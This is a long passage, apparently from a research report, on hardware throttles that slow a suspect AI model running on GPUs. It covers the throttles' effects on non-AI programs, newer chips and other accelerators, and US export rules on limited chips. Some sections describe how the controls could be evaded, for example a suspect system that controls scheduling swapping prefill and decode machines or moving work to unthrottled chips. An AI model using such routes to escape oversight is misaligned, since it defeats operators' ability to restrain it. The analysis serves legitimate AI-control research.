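To see how the throttles affect other kinds of work, Ma and Forzani ran six programs from NVIDIA's *CUDA Samples*, a collection of examples for programmers. The six cover scientific computing, graphics and data format conversion. They ran each program alone, with its default settings, on the simulated A100 and compared its throttled speed with its normal speed.

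All three L2 throttles slowed the six programs much less than they slowed the language-model kernel they were meant for. So did the shared-memory throttle, except on FDTD3d, which simulates how waves spread through a three-dimensional volume. FDTD3d repeatedly updates every point using the values of nearby points, a pattern called a stencil. With a radius of four, each update uses 24 neighbors, and the threads exchange many of these values through shared memory. Stencils are common in physics, weather and seismic software, so other programs that use them may also be exceptions.

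The samples are a weak basis for a general claim. The collection has about 180 programs, and NVIDIA warns that they are "not intended for performance benchmarking". Cui asked about a similar warning on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Why "the CUDA Samples are not meant for performance measurements"?*. A respondent replied that most samples demonstrate particular methods and may not be written for the highest speed, but also reported regularly using one of them to estimate memory bandwidth.

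A program that makes poor use of the chip can seem more tolerant of a throttle than a well-written version would be. If it leaves most of the L2's bandwidth idle, it may run just as fast under a cap that would slow the better version. Small default inputs could have a similar effect. A sample with 4 MB of data may lose little speed when the cache shrinks to 5 MB, while a real job with 30 MB would fit in the normal cache but not in the throttled one. A poorly written program can also seem less tolerant, because it may have too few requests in flight to hide a slower L2.

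None of the throttles depends on what a calculation is for, so they would also slow harmless AI systems. A smaller cache would probably slow scientific programs that multiply large matrices, because these reuse data much as prefill does. Ray tracing, which follows light through a scene and reads from scattered addresses, might be sensitive to a slower L2.

Simulation errors add to the uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, probed the caches of four real GPUs and compared Accel-Sim's predictions with measured times for 53 programs. One was the A800, a close relative of the A100. Its L2 has 40 slices and 16 ways per set, as in the Princeton model. Even so, Accel-Sim's average error on the A800 was 32.5% with NVIDIA's published sizes and speeds, and 28% after Wang and colleagues added their findings about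 the caches.

Errors for individual programs could be much larger. On the H20, a newer chip, the simulator overestimated the running time of a fluid-flow program by 145%. A more accurate model of the L1 and L2 caches reduced the error to 7%. Wang and colleagues did not use the Princeton configuration, so these figures do not apply directly to the six samples. But they show that simulating a simplified L2 can cause large errors in estimates of how much a non-AI program depends on the memory system.

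The six programs show that a deep memory cut can slow some GPU programs more than others, but they don't show how much it would slow a typical scientific or graphics job. A better test would use full applications with realistic amounts of data, including some that rely heavily on the cache.

### Disabling cores instead

Ma and Forzani compared their throttles with the simplest way to limit arithmetic, disabling some of the chip's cores. Disabling cores slowed nearly all of the six sample programs along with prefill.

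Disabling cores can still slow one phase of a language model, prefill, much more than the other, decode. *Nexus* (2025) describes a system that runs the two phases side by side on separate groups of cores. In its tests on a real GPU, prefill time was roughly inversely proportional to the number of cores, so halving the cores about doubled the time. Decode sped up by less than 3% with each additional tenth of the cores beyond half, so disabling half the cores would lengthen decode by only about 16% at most.

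Deeper cuts would affect decode more, because each core can have only a limited number of memory requests pending at once. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) reports that the A6000, a workstation GPU, needs 16 cores, or 19% of its total, to reach 80% of the memory bandwidth it achieves with all of them. That is at most 38 GB a second per core. At the same rate, an A100 with 2,039 GB a second of bandwidth would need more than 40 of its 108 cores to reach 80% of that bandwidth.

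Disabling cores across the whole chip is also the least selective option. If programs run on separate cores, an operator could disable only the suspect model's cores. This would slow or stop the model, while other programs would keep their cores and might gain memory bandwidth. Ma and Forzani did not test this.

Ma and Forzani also did not simulate a limit on the Tensor Cores alone. Many non-AI programs never use these units, so such a limit might slow prefill without slowing those programs. They argue that stalling individual arithmetic units would require expensive changes inside each core. That may be a good reason to prefer memory throttles, but their comparison still omits what could be the most selective limit on arithmetic.

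### Costs nobody has measured

The Princeton study gives no figures for chip timing or power, although both could affect customers who never need the throttle. Forzani implemented the command-checking circuit at register-transfer level, and Malek did the same for the shared-memory throttle. For the three L2 throttles, the study reports only designs and simulations.

Even a throttle that is off might add a small delay. If the circuit for L2 latency added one cycle to every request, which normally takes about 200 cycles, decode would run about 0.3% slower, because it spends an estimated 57% of its time waiting for the L2. Designers could avoid this with a bypass around the buffer. Reducing the clock speed by 1% would have a larger effect, slowing any program limited by arithmetic by about 1%.

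Storing 10,000 extra bits probably takes negligible power on a large GPU. Sending all L2 traffic through extra buffers could use more, because hundreds of wires in each of 40 banks would switch whenever data passed. A throttled chip could also use more energy per token. If it drew half its usual power at a fifth of its usual speed, each token would take two and a half times as much energy.

Ma and Forzani expect that manufacturers could easily verify familiar circuits, or check that they work correctly in every situation, but report no verification results for the complete design. Four throttles with eight levels each have 4,096 combined settings, and the chip must be able to switch between them during a calculation without losing a request or changing a result. Customers would rarely use most of these settings, so a fault that the manufacturer's tests missed might first appear in an emergency.

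The largest gap is how a throttle affects other users of the same chip. Ma and Forzani ran every program alone, so each of the six samples had the whole reduced cache to itself. On a shared chip, a throttled prefill kernel would keep filling the same two ways with its own data, pushing out data that another program needs. It would also read more from DRAM, leaving less bandwidth for other programs. The congestion statistics suggest which throttles would interfere least, but measuring how much another program slows down would require running the two together.

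Many GPUs run only a single large model, so the people most affected by a throttle would be other users of that model. In the decode test, 128 conversations share each pass through the weights, so slowing the chip to restrain one of them would slow the other 127. An operator could avoid this by moving the suspect conversation to a separate chip before switching on the throttle.

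## Would the same throttles work on newer GPUs and other accelerators?

The four throttles would probably still slow language models on NVIDIA's newer GPUs, but the cache throttle might need deeper cuts and the shared-memory throttle might need a new design. Chips without a cache, such as Groq's, would need different throttles. Ma and Forzani simulated only the A100, which dates from 2020, so predictions for later hardware must be based on specifications and on benchmarks of unthrottled chips.

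Ma and Forzani expect their results to carry over because nearly all GPUs, whoever makes them, have the memory resources that the throttles restrict. Newer NVIDIA chips still pass data through an L2 cache, and their shared memory, though larger, is still divided into banks. They accept that the strength and ranking of the throttles may change.

Benchmarks suggest that newer GPUs keep the same basic memory structure. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports that shared memory takes about 30 cycles to respond on both the A100 and a Hopper chip. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compares Hopper with a consumer chip from the next generation, Blackwell. Bank conflicts still slow shared memory on the Blackwell chip, and they worsen faster than on Hopper as more warps use the memory.

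### Faster arithmetic

The table compares the A100 with the H100 and with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-center GPU. The last column divides arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth.

| GPU | Cores | L2 cache | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit operations per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 108 | 40 MB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 trillion | 156 |
| H100 | 132 | 50 MB | 3.35 TB/s | 990 trillion | 295 |
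| Rubin | 224 | "Large" | 19.2 TB/s | 4,000 trillion | 208 |

The H100 figures come from *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), and Rubin's arithmetic speed comes from *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). NVIDIA says only that Rubin's L2 is large. It first advertised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, then lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s (PCWPlus, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*). Rubin is already in mass production, and NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). A standard rack holds 72 GPUs.

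Over the longer run, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit arithmetic speed in NVIDIA's data-center GPUs up to 2025 doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth less than threefold.

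Rubin seems to break the trend only for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it can do 17,500 trillion operations a second, or 911 for each byte it reads from memory. Each 8-bit weight takes one byte instead of two, so a decode step does about two operations per byte for every token in the batch. By the roofline rule, memory bandwidth would limit the speed of batches of up to roughly 450 tokens on Rubin, compared with about 160 on the A100.

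A cap on DRAM bandwidth should therefore slow decode over a wider range of batch sizes on newer GPUs, and a milder cap should be enough to slow prefill. By the roofline rule, the 4,096-token multiplication in the Princeton study slows once bandwidth falls below 9% of normal on an A100, 17% on an H100, and 26% on Rubin. The Rubin figure assumes that all the numbers are 8-bit.

A DRAM cap may slow real prefill more than Ma and Forzani's figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues simulated an H100 running BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% lengthened prefill by 17%, and cutting it to 1.5 TB/s, less than half of normal, lengthened it by 32%. Most of the extra time came from operations other than matrix multiplication, such as the normalization steps between layers, which do little arithmetic on each number. Ma and Forzani left these small operations out of their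 totals.

### Hopper's Tensor Memory Accelerator

Hopper, the H100's generation, introduced the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a dedicated engine that calculates addresses and copies blocks of a matrix into shared memory while the program does other work. Ma and Forzani point out that the data still passes through the L2 cache, so throttles there should remain effective. That argument is convincing for throttles on the cache's size and response rate. But the engine also makes it easier for software to request data far in advance, which could hide the delay from a slower L2, so the L2 latency throttle could be less effective on Hopper.

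Hiding the throttle's longest delay on an A100 takes about 25 KB of data in flight per core, by Little's law. If the delay in nanoseconds were the same, an H100 would need 34 KB per core, which should fit easily in the core's 256 KB of shared memory and L1 cache. Rubin would need 116 KB per core because its bandwidth is much higher, so the delay would be harder to hide.

Current software is far from hiding even the normal memory delay. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) reports that decode used only 32% of peak memory bandwidth when the 70-billion-parameter Llama ran on four H100s with a batch of 32. The paper attributes this to memory latency that the chip cannot hide behind calculation, the time needed to start each kernel, and inefficient sharing of data between cores. In separate tests, single matrix multiplications reached full bandwidth only when they read more than about 1 GB,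 far more than a typical weight matrix holds.

Adding L2 latency should therefore still slow decode on an H100. In the Hopper benchmarks, a DRAM read took on average about 2.1 times as long as an L2 read. If the L2 part of a DRAM read took eight times as long, the whole read would take about 4.3 times as long, close to the factor of five estimated for an A100. A complete model would slow down less, because the time to start kernels would not change.

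Another Rubin feature could weaken this throttle. On earlier chips, a kernel that needs another kernel's results may have to wait until all of them are ready. Rubin lets it start on each part of its work as soon as the inputs for that part are available. So while a throttled decode kernel finishes its last few instructions, the next kernel could do some of the work that doesn't depend on them.

### Blackwell's larger cache

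The B200, a data-center chip from the Blackwell generation, consists of two dies that work as one GPU. It has 148 cores and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that the B200 has four L2 partitions, twice as many as Hopper. If each were as large as an H100 partition, the total would be about 100 MB, and cutting it to an eighth would leave 12.5 MB, compared with 5 MB on the A100.

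A cache can hold more numbers when each one uses fewer bits. The 100 MB weight matrix in the Princeton test would shrink to about 25 MB with 4-bit weights. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests of language models on the B200, the share of requests served from L2 without going to DRAM rose from 68% with 16-bit numbers to 84% with 4-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing L2 beyond about 30 MB brought little benefit for language models on a chip like the H100. Removing the first few ways of a larger cache would therefore probably have almost no effect.

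Very deep cuts could slow newer GPUs more than the A100. If the L2 cache allowed no reuse, 16-bit prefill using tiles of 128 by 128 results could reach at most 41% of peak speed on an A100 and 22% on an H100. Larger tiles would reduce the slowdown, since tiles of 256 by 256 need half as much data per calculation. On Blackwell, two neighboring groups of threads can also share their inputs, which would help too.

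The same arithmetic suggests that the L2 response limiter should be more effective on newer GPUs. With the same tiles, the L2 would have to deliver about 5 TB/s on an A100 and 15 TB/s on an H100 to run the prefill kernel at peak speed. Programmers can reduce this demand with larger tiles, but the limiter would still cap the remaining traffic.

The case for the cache throttle is weaker on some AMD GPUs. Zhang and colleagues note that the MI300X has a 256 MB last-level cache. An eighth of that is 32 MB, slightly more than the amount they found sufficient on an H100. A manufacturer would have to either use a finer mask that could close nearly the whole cache or rely on the bandwidth throttles.

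### Blackwell's tensor memory

Blackwell also changes the last part of the route to the Tensor Cores. An A100's Tensor Cores take their inputs from registers, while Hopper's can read them directly from shared memory. Blackwell adds 256 KB of tensor memory to each core, for the Tensor Cores alone. Its Tensor Cores can take inputs from shared memory or tensor memory, and they write their results to tensor memory.

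This is the most serious problem for the shared-memory throttle, and Ma and Forzani do not discuss it. New data still has to pass through shared memory on its way to tensor memory, but a program can then reuse it without reading shared memory again. Attention could benefit in particular, because it consists of several calculations in a row whose intermediate results can stay in tensor memory.

The Princeton arbiter may also be in the wrong place. It chooses among requests from the 32 threads of a warp, but on Blackwell a single thread can start a matrix multiplication, and the Tensor Core then fetches the inputs itself. If those reads bypass the circuit that handles requests from ordinary threads, an arbiter there would slow other programs more than prefill. Limiting the Tensor Cores' own reads from both stores could fix this, and might also avoid slowing many non-AI programs.

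### TPUs, Groq and Cerebras

Ma and Forzani's argument covers only GPUs. Three other kinds of AI chip have no shared L2 cache in which hardware automatically controls what is kept. The table gives the nearest counterpart to each throttle, inferred from how the chips work.

| GPU throttle | Google's TPUs | Groq's chips | Cerebras's wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ways | None | None | None |
| L2 latency | Delay copies from HBM | None | Delay data sent between cores |
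| L2 response rate | Space out copies from HBM | None | Cap traffic between cores |
| Shared-memory ports | Limit reads by the matrix units | None | Limit each core's reads from its own memory |

Google's TPUs use HBM, as GPUs do, but software manages their on-chip memory. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, determines what to copy from HBM, when to copy it and where to put it. Closing part of a GPU's cache is safe because the chip can fetch any missing data again. But if part of a TPU's on-chip memory were closed, a program compiled to use that part would fail unless someone recompiled it for a smaller memory.

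A limit on copies from HBM would work, because programs already wait for copies to finish. It would behave like a DRAM cap and slow decode more than prefill. Delaying each copy would probably do less, since the compiler knows the order in which the weights are needed and can start copying early. To slow prefill, a throttle would have to act between the on-chip memory and the matrix units.

Groq's chips are the hardest case. They keep both the weights and the key-value cache in on-chip memory and use no HBM. *SHIP* (Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues) describes a group of 72 first-generation chips with 16.56 GB in total, or 230 MB each, so a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them. The compiler schedules every instruction on every chip according to the exact cycle in which each number will arrive. If a throttle delayed a number by even one cycle, the arithmetic unit would calculate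 with the wrong data. None of the four throttles could therefore work on such a chip without corrupting the results.

Groq's design offers other ways to slow a model. A throttle could lower the clock of all the chips together, which would keep them in step. It could also prolong waits of unpredictable length, such as waits for data from the host computer, because the chips have an instruction that realigns their circuits afterwards. Each group of chips works on a few layers and passes its results to the next, so a pause in one group would eventually hold up the whole model. But an operator can route work around a faulty group of eight chips, so the throttle would have to cover the spare chips too.

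Cerebras makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, with the memory spread among its cores. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four wafers. The wafer has no L2 or HBM to throttle, but its cores exchange data over a network on the wafer. Capping that traffic should slow a model without changing its results, if the cores wait for data to arrive. Limiting each core's reads from its own memory would be closer to the Princeton shared-memory throttle, but would require a circuit in every core.

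### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Some operators now run prefill and decode on different machines. A prefill machine processes the user's input, produces the first token and sends the key-value cache over a network to a decode machine, which generates the rest of the answer. This prevents a long input from delaying answers to other users. Zhang and colleagues list NVIDIA's Dynamo software, Mooncake and DeepSeek among the systems that work this way.

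Running prefill and decode on separate machines lets an operator slow one without slowing the other. A smaller cache or less on-chip bandwidth would slow the prefill machines, and a slower L2 or less DRAM bandwidth would slow the decode machines. Slowing prefill would delay the start of each answer. Slowing decode would make the answer take longer to generate, which would do more to restrain an agent that reasons at length before it acts. Bitar and colleagues report that reasoning models generate 2 to 10 times as many tokens as other models for the same input.

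Separate machines also make the L2 latency throttle more dependable. That throttle becomes less effective in batches of more than about 500 tokens, but a machine that only decodes will usually run much smaller batches. Zhang and colleagues consider even batches of 256 conversations rare in practice.

But swapping the machines' roles could get around the throttles. Extra L2 latency hardly slows prefill, so if an operator applied it only to the decode machines, anyone who controlled the scheduling software could give those machines the prefill work and move decode to the unthrottled ones. Zhang and colleagues' plan for a chatbot service has 8 prefill machines and 17 decode machines. If all 25 used the same chips and the delay worked as in the Princeton simulation, the swap would raise decode from 20% of its normal capacity to about 47%, with almost no loss in prefill. To prevent this, each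 machine would need throttles for both phases, and the operator would have to switch on both when the suspect system could reassign machines.

Chips built for one phase would not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues designed a prefill chip with cheaper, slower memory and a decode chip with about half the H100's arithmetic speed, but deliberately kept each able to run the other phase. In simulation, the prefill chip reached 80% of an H100's decode speed, and the decode chip reached 69% of an H100's prefill speed.

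A cluster may also combine chips with different memory systems. Thunder Compute's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026) lists the Groq 3 as the part of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform intended for fast decode. If the Groq 3 keeps the fixed timing of the first-generation Groq chip, adding L2 latency to the Rubin GPUs would have little effect on a model that decodes on Groq chips. The operator would have to slow the Groq chips by other means, such as their clock, and stop the model from moving its decode work back to unthrottled GPUs.

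## What have deliberately limited chips shown?

Nobody has built a GPU with the Princeton throttles, but NVIDIA has sold several chips that it slowed on purpose, mostly to comply with US export rules on sales to China. Their limits are static, and none cuts memory bandwidth by more than a quarter. These chips suggest that cutting memory bandwidth barely affects games, though the roofline rule predicts a much larger loss for language models. They also show how users adapt when a chip has little of one resource and plenty of another.

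| Chip | Compared with | What NVIDIA reduced |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links to other chips, from 600 to 400 GB/s |
| H800 | H100 | Links to other chips, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic |
| H20 | H100 | 16-bit arithmetic, from 990 to 148 trillion operations a second |
| RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | Peak AI arithmetic, by 29% |
| RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5090D | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s, and capacity, from 32 to 24 GB |
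| RTX 6000D | RTX Pro 6000 | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 to about 1,398 GB/s |

### Export rules that left out memory

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began requiring licenses for chips that exceeded two thresholds at once. One was for arithmetic speed and the other was for the speed of a chip's links to other chips, not counting its traffic with memory. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and later the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the original A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, on the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use.

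A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses too. It also gave the arithmetic measure its present name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

The count leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles advertised speeds. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. The rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Otherwise, a company could have bought many small chips instead of one large one. The lowest thresholds were a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, and a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

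NVIDIA's H20 is just under both limits, with a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and, given its area of 814 square millimeters, a density of 2.9. Because the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, NVIDIA could give the H20 4.0 TB/s, more than the 3.35 TB/s of the H100, which China could not buy.

BIS began to control memory bandwidth in December 2024, but only for HBM stacks sold separately, not for those already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the limit as 2 GB per second per square millimeter, which every stack then in production exceeded.

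### What the H20 can and cannot do

The H20 is close to the reverse of a memory-throttled chip, since it has slow arithmetic and fast memory. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 report by the US think tank IFP, described the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 for inference. The roofline rule predicts about this speedup for decode with a small batch, because the H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth. Its predictions for other work are very different. The table gives the highest speeds the rule allows, in trillions of operations a second.

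| Work | Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one conversation | 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Decode, 128 conversations | 123 | 412 | 148 | 36% |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | 1,755 | 990 | 148 | 15% |

The two chips are equally fast at about 44 operations per byte, or roughly 45 conversations in a batch. Above that, the H20 is slower because its arithmetic speed limits it. Long conversations shift the comparison back toward the H20 because their key-value caches are large.

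A limit on arithmetic thus slows prefill and training but can leave decode speed unchanged. IFP accepted that the H20 was not particularly fast at training. But it argued that developers increasingly use inference to produce training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It therefore urged the government to also consider memory bandwidth when deciding whether a chip needs a license.

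### The order of April 2025

Within days, on April 9, 2025, the government told NVIDIA that the H20 now needed a license for export to China, as did any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* reported that the government also restricted AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

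NVIDIA's disclosure doesn't give a number for the limit. Read literally, it would put the limit at the H20's 4,000 GB/s, but the chips NVIDIA then prepared for China were far slower. heise online's *Cat and mouse* reported an early estimate from a Chinese securities company that the next chip would have 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s. Later press reports put the limit at 1,400 GB/s.

The nearest official text is an amendment to the annual defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It would have defined an advanced chip as one with at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of link bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s combined. A chip could also qualify through its TPP and density. Two senators proposed the amendment, and it does not prove what the April order required. However, the RTX 6000D's memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s would be a strange choice unless the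 order's limit was 1,400 GB/s. The RTX 5090D V2 is also under that limit, at 1,344 GB/s, and adding the roughly 128 GB/s of its connection to the host computer leaves it well below the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s.

### The thresholds of January 2026

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was the first published rule to set a memory limit for complete AI chips. It has been in force since January 15 and covers exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 GB/s. These chips still need a license, but BIS now reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

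Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed, in gigabytes per second, of all the connections between a chip and its DRAM. This includes connections to HBM in the same package and to ordinary graphics memory outside it. If a chip reaches some DRAM over its links to other devices, that traffic may count toward its "interconnect bandwidth" instead, but it has to count toward one or the other, so a manufacturer cannot lower the total by moving memory elsewhere.

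The thresholds closely fit two products listed as examples in the rule. NVIDIA's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and reads 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and reads 6,000 GB/s. The B200, with 8,000 GB/s and more than twice the H200's arithmetic speed, exceeds both limits.

An exporter must also keep the total TPP of a product's shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of what US customers have received, and have a US laboratory test samples to confirm the chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, links and memory capacity. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, read the testing requirement as a sign that BIS no longer trusted exporters' own figures. Even so, the policy seems to favor sales. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed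 staff to speed up approvals.

The January thresholds still appear to be in force as of December 2026. BIS issued another large rule on November 19, but none of the changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) affects them. The new rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so a data center's memory bandwidth does not count toward the limit.

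If the press reports are right, the 1,400 GB/s threshold determined whether a chip needed a license at all. BIS uses the 6,500 GB/s threshold to decide how to treat a license application. By the roofline rule, a chip at 6,500 GB/s could decode 4.6 times as fast for a single user as one at 1,400 GB/s.

### The RTX 5090D V2: one processor, two memories

The RTX 5090D is a gaming card for China, and the RTX 5090D V2 is its successor. Both have the same processor, so they are the closest thing on the market to one chip with and without a memory throttle. The 5090D has 16 memory chips, each of which holds 2 GB and delivers 112 GB/s. The V2 has 12, which gives it a quarter less of both bandwidth and capacity.

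Games run about 2% slower on the 5090D V2 than on the 5090D. The V2 has three quarters of the 5090D's memory bandwidth, so any work that depends entirely on memory speed takes a third longer. If bandwidth alone caused the 2% slowdown, memory speed limited the 5090D for only about 6% of the time it spent on each frame.

A deep cut would still slow games. At 1/8 of normal bandwidth, the same 6% would take eight times as long, and games would lose at least 30% of their speed. The loss would be larger than that because parts of the frame now limited by arithmetic would become limited by memory too. A kernel that depended entirely on bandwidth would lose 87.5% of its speed.

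Rendering, the production of finished images from 3D scenes, should fall between games and language models. A scene that fits in 24 GB will render at most 25% slower on the V2, and the loss will be smaller if the processor spends much of its time on arithmetic. A 28 GB scene fits only on the 5090D. The V2 would have to fetch part of it from the host computer over a much slower connection, which some rendering programs can't do.

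The specifications can also be used to estimate the separate effects of bandwidth and capacity on language models. The next table shows the highest estimated decode speed for one user, in tokens per second, on the two real cards and on two hypothetical cards, one with only the bandwidth cut and one with only the capacity cut. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters (16 GB of weights) and the larger has 14 billion (28 GB). A 24 GB card therefore has to leave about 5 GB of the larger model in the host computer and read it at about 64 GB/s for every token.

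| Memory | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB at 1,792 GB/s (RTX 5090D) | 112 | 64 |
| 32 GB at 1,344 GB/s | 84 | 48 |
| 24 GB at 1,792 GB/s | 112 | 11 |
| 24 GB at 1,344 GB/s (RTX 5090D V2) | 84 | 11 |

Reducing memory bandwidth lowers each model's performance by 25%. Reducing memory capacity doesn't affect the smaller model, but it lowers the larger one's performance by more than 80%. A test that used only one large model could therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the bandwidth cut. The Princeton throttles don't change DRAM capacity, so the smaller model is the fairer comparison.

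The 25% loss is an upper limit. Chen's timings of real GPUs suggest that the actual loss would be smaller, because decode often used only part of the available bandwidth. Prefill should hardly slow at all as long as the model fits in memory. With those qualifications, the results for the two cards and the simulations of non-AI programs suggest that a modest cut in memory bandwidth can slow decode several times as much as it slows other work.

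The RTX 6000D, an NVIDIA card for workstations and servers, uses graphics memory instead of HBM. Its bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s is 35% of the H20's, so an H20 could decode small batches almost three times as fast.

The owner of a V2 can easily make up for its lack of memory capacity by storing the larger model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16. This shrinks them to 14 GB, which fits on the card, and raises the limit to 96 tokens a second. That is faster than the 16-bit version runs on the unrestricted 5090D, usually with only a small loss of quality. The 8-bit version would reach 128 tokens a second on the 5090D.

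### Better designs within the rules

Chip designers, like users, can adapt to limits. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best chips a company could design within the export limits then in force. Their best designs ran prefill 4% faster and decode 27% faster than an existing style of restricted chip. David Wentzlaff also worked on the Princeton throttles.

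The difference between those numbers is expected under rules that mainly limit arithmetic. Prefill already runs close to the arithmetic limit, so a better design can speed it up only a little. Decode depends on memory, which the rules left largely to the designer. Nvidia used the same freedom in designing the H20.

Ning and Wentzlaff then asked how well the measure used in a rule predicts a chip's speed on language models. Designs with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can perform very differently because their caches and memory differ. Compared with limiting arithmetic speed alone, adding limits on such features narrowed the spread of running times by a factor of up to 42.4.

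With a narrower spread, the limit misses fewer chips that are good at AI and restricts fewer that are bad at it. Ning and Wentzlaff propose using such limits to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, in place of rules that depend on whether a company markets a chip for data centers. The RTX 5090D V2 is a mild commercial example of such a chip. Ning and Wentzlaff's results come from modeled designs, though, and a rule that predicts the speed of today's software may become less accurate once programmers adapt to the rule.

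### DeepSeek and the H800

The best-known case of adaptation is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose links to other chips run at less than half the H100's speed. Like Mixtral, V3 sends each token to only a few of its experts. The experts are spread over many machines, so tokens have to travel back and forth between machines at every layer. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said this traffic took about as long as the calculations. Doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

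DeepSeek's engineers changed both the model and the software. They limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced the traffic between machines. They scheduled the work so that the chips could process one group of tokens while sending another, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix multiplication among several chips, because it needs fast links.

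The links never ran faster than NVIDIA had set them, but DeepSeek's adaptation reduced the limit's effect on training. The adaptation took up 20 cores, or 15% of the chip's total. Nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison, so it is unknown how much speed DeepSeek lost overall. Some of the changes would also have helped on H100s, because much of the traffic ran between machines, over a network that the H800's limit did not affect.

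The H800 also kept the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which DeepSeek's software could use to compensate for the slower links. A deep cut to memory would be harder to compensate for, because nearly every calculation needs data from memory. DeepSeek's chief executive still said, in remarks quoted by IFP, that the company's main problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

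### Limiters that had to recognize a program

In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, NVIDIA gave its RTX 3060 a more selective limiter, meant to detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. Ethereum mining was limited by memory bandwidth, much as small-batch decode is. A permanent cut in bandwidth would therefore have deterred miners, but it would also have slowed some games.

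The RTX 3060's mining limiter failed within weeks of the launch. NVIDIA put a revised version on other RTX 30 cards from May 2021, but miners had recovered about 70% of full mining speed by that autumn and all of it by May 2022. The limiter still reduced the cards' value to miners for about a year, which may have been long enough to matter commercially. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022.

NVIDIA limits the RTX 5090D, launched in January 2025, to 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity, according to its specifications, compared with 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. Halving the lower figure to remove sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750, just under the export threshold of 4,800. Both cards have the same memory bandwidth, so decode for one user should run equally fast.

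Press reports at the time described an additional limiter in the 5090D that would detect AI work and slow it down. The reports do not establish how much it slowed that work or whether users could bypass it, so they add little to the evidence from mining.

A memory throttle caps a resource for every program without having to identify any of them, so disguising a program does not get it past the cap. But the throttle also restricts harmless programs with similar needs, whereas the mining limiter was meant to leave games unaffected.

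### Can software win back the loss?

As with added delay, Ma and Forzani argue that their kernels leave software little room to recover speed after any of the cuts. They chose tiles of 128 by 128 results because this size is close to the best on various hardware configurations. But they tuned the kernels for normal chips, and report no test of kernels retuned for a throttled chip.

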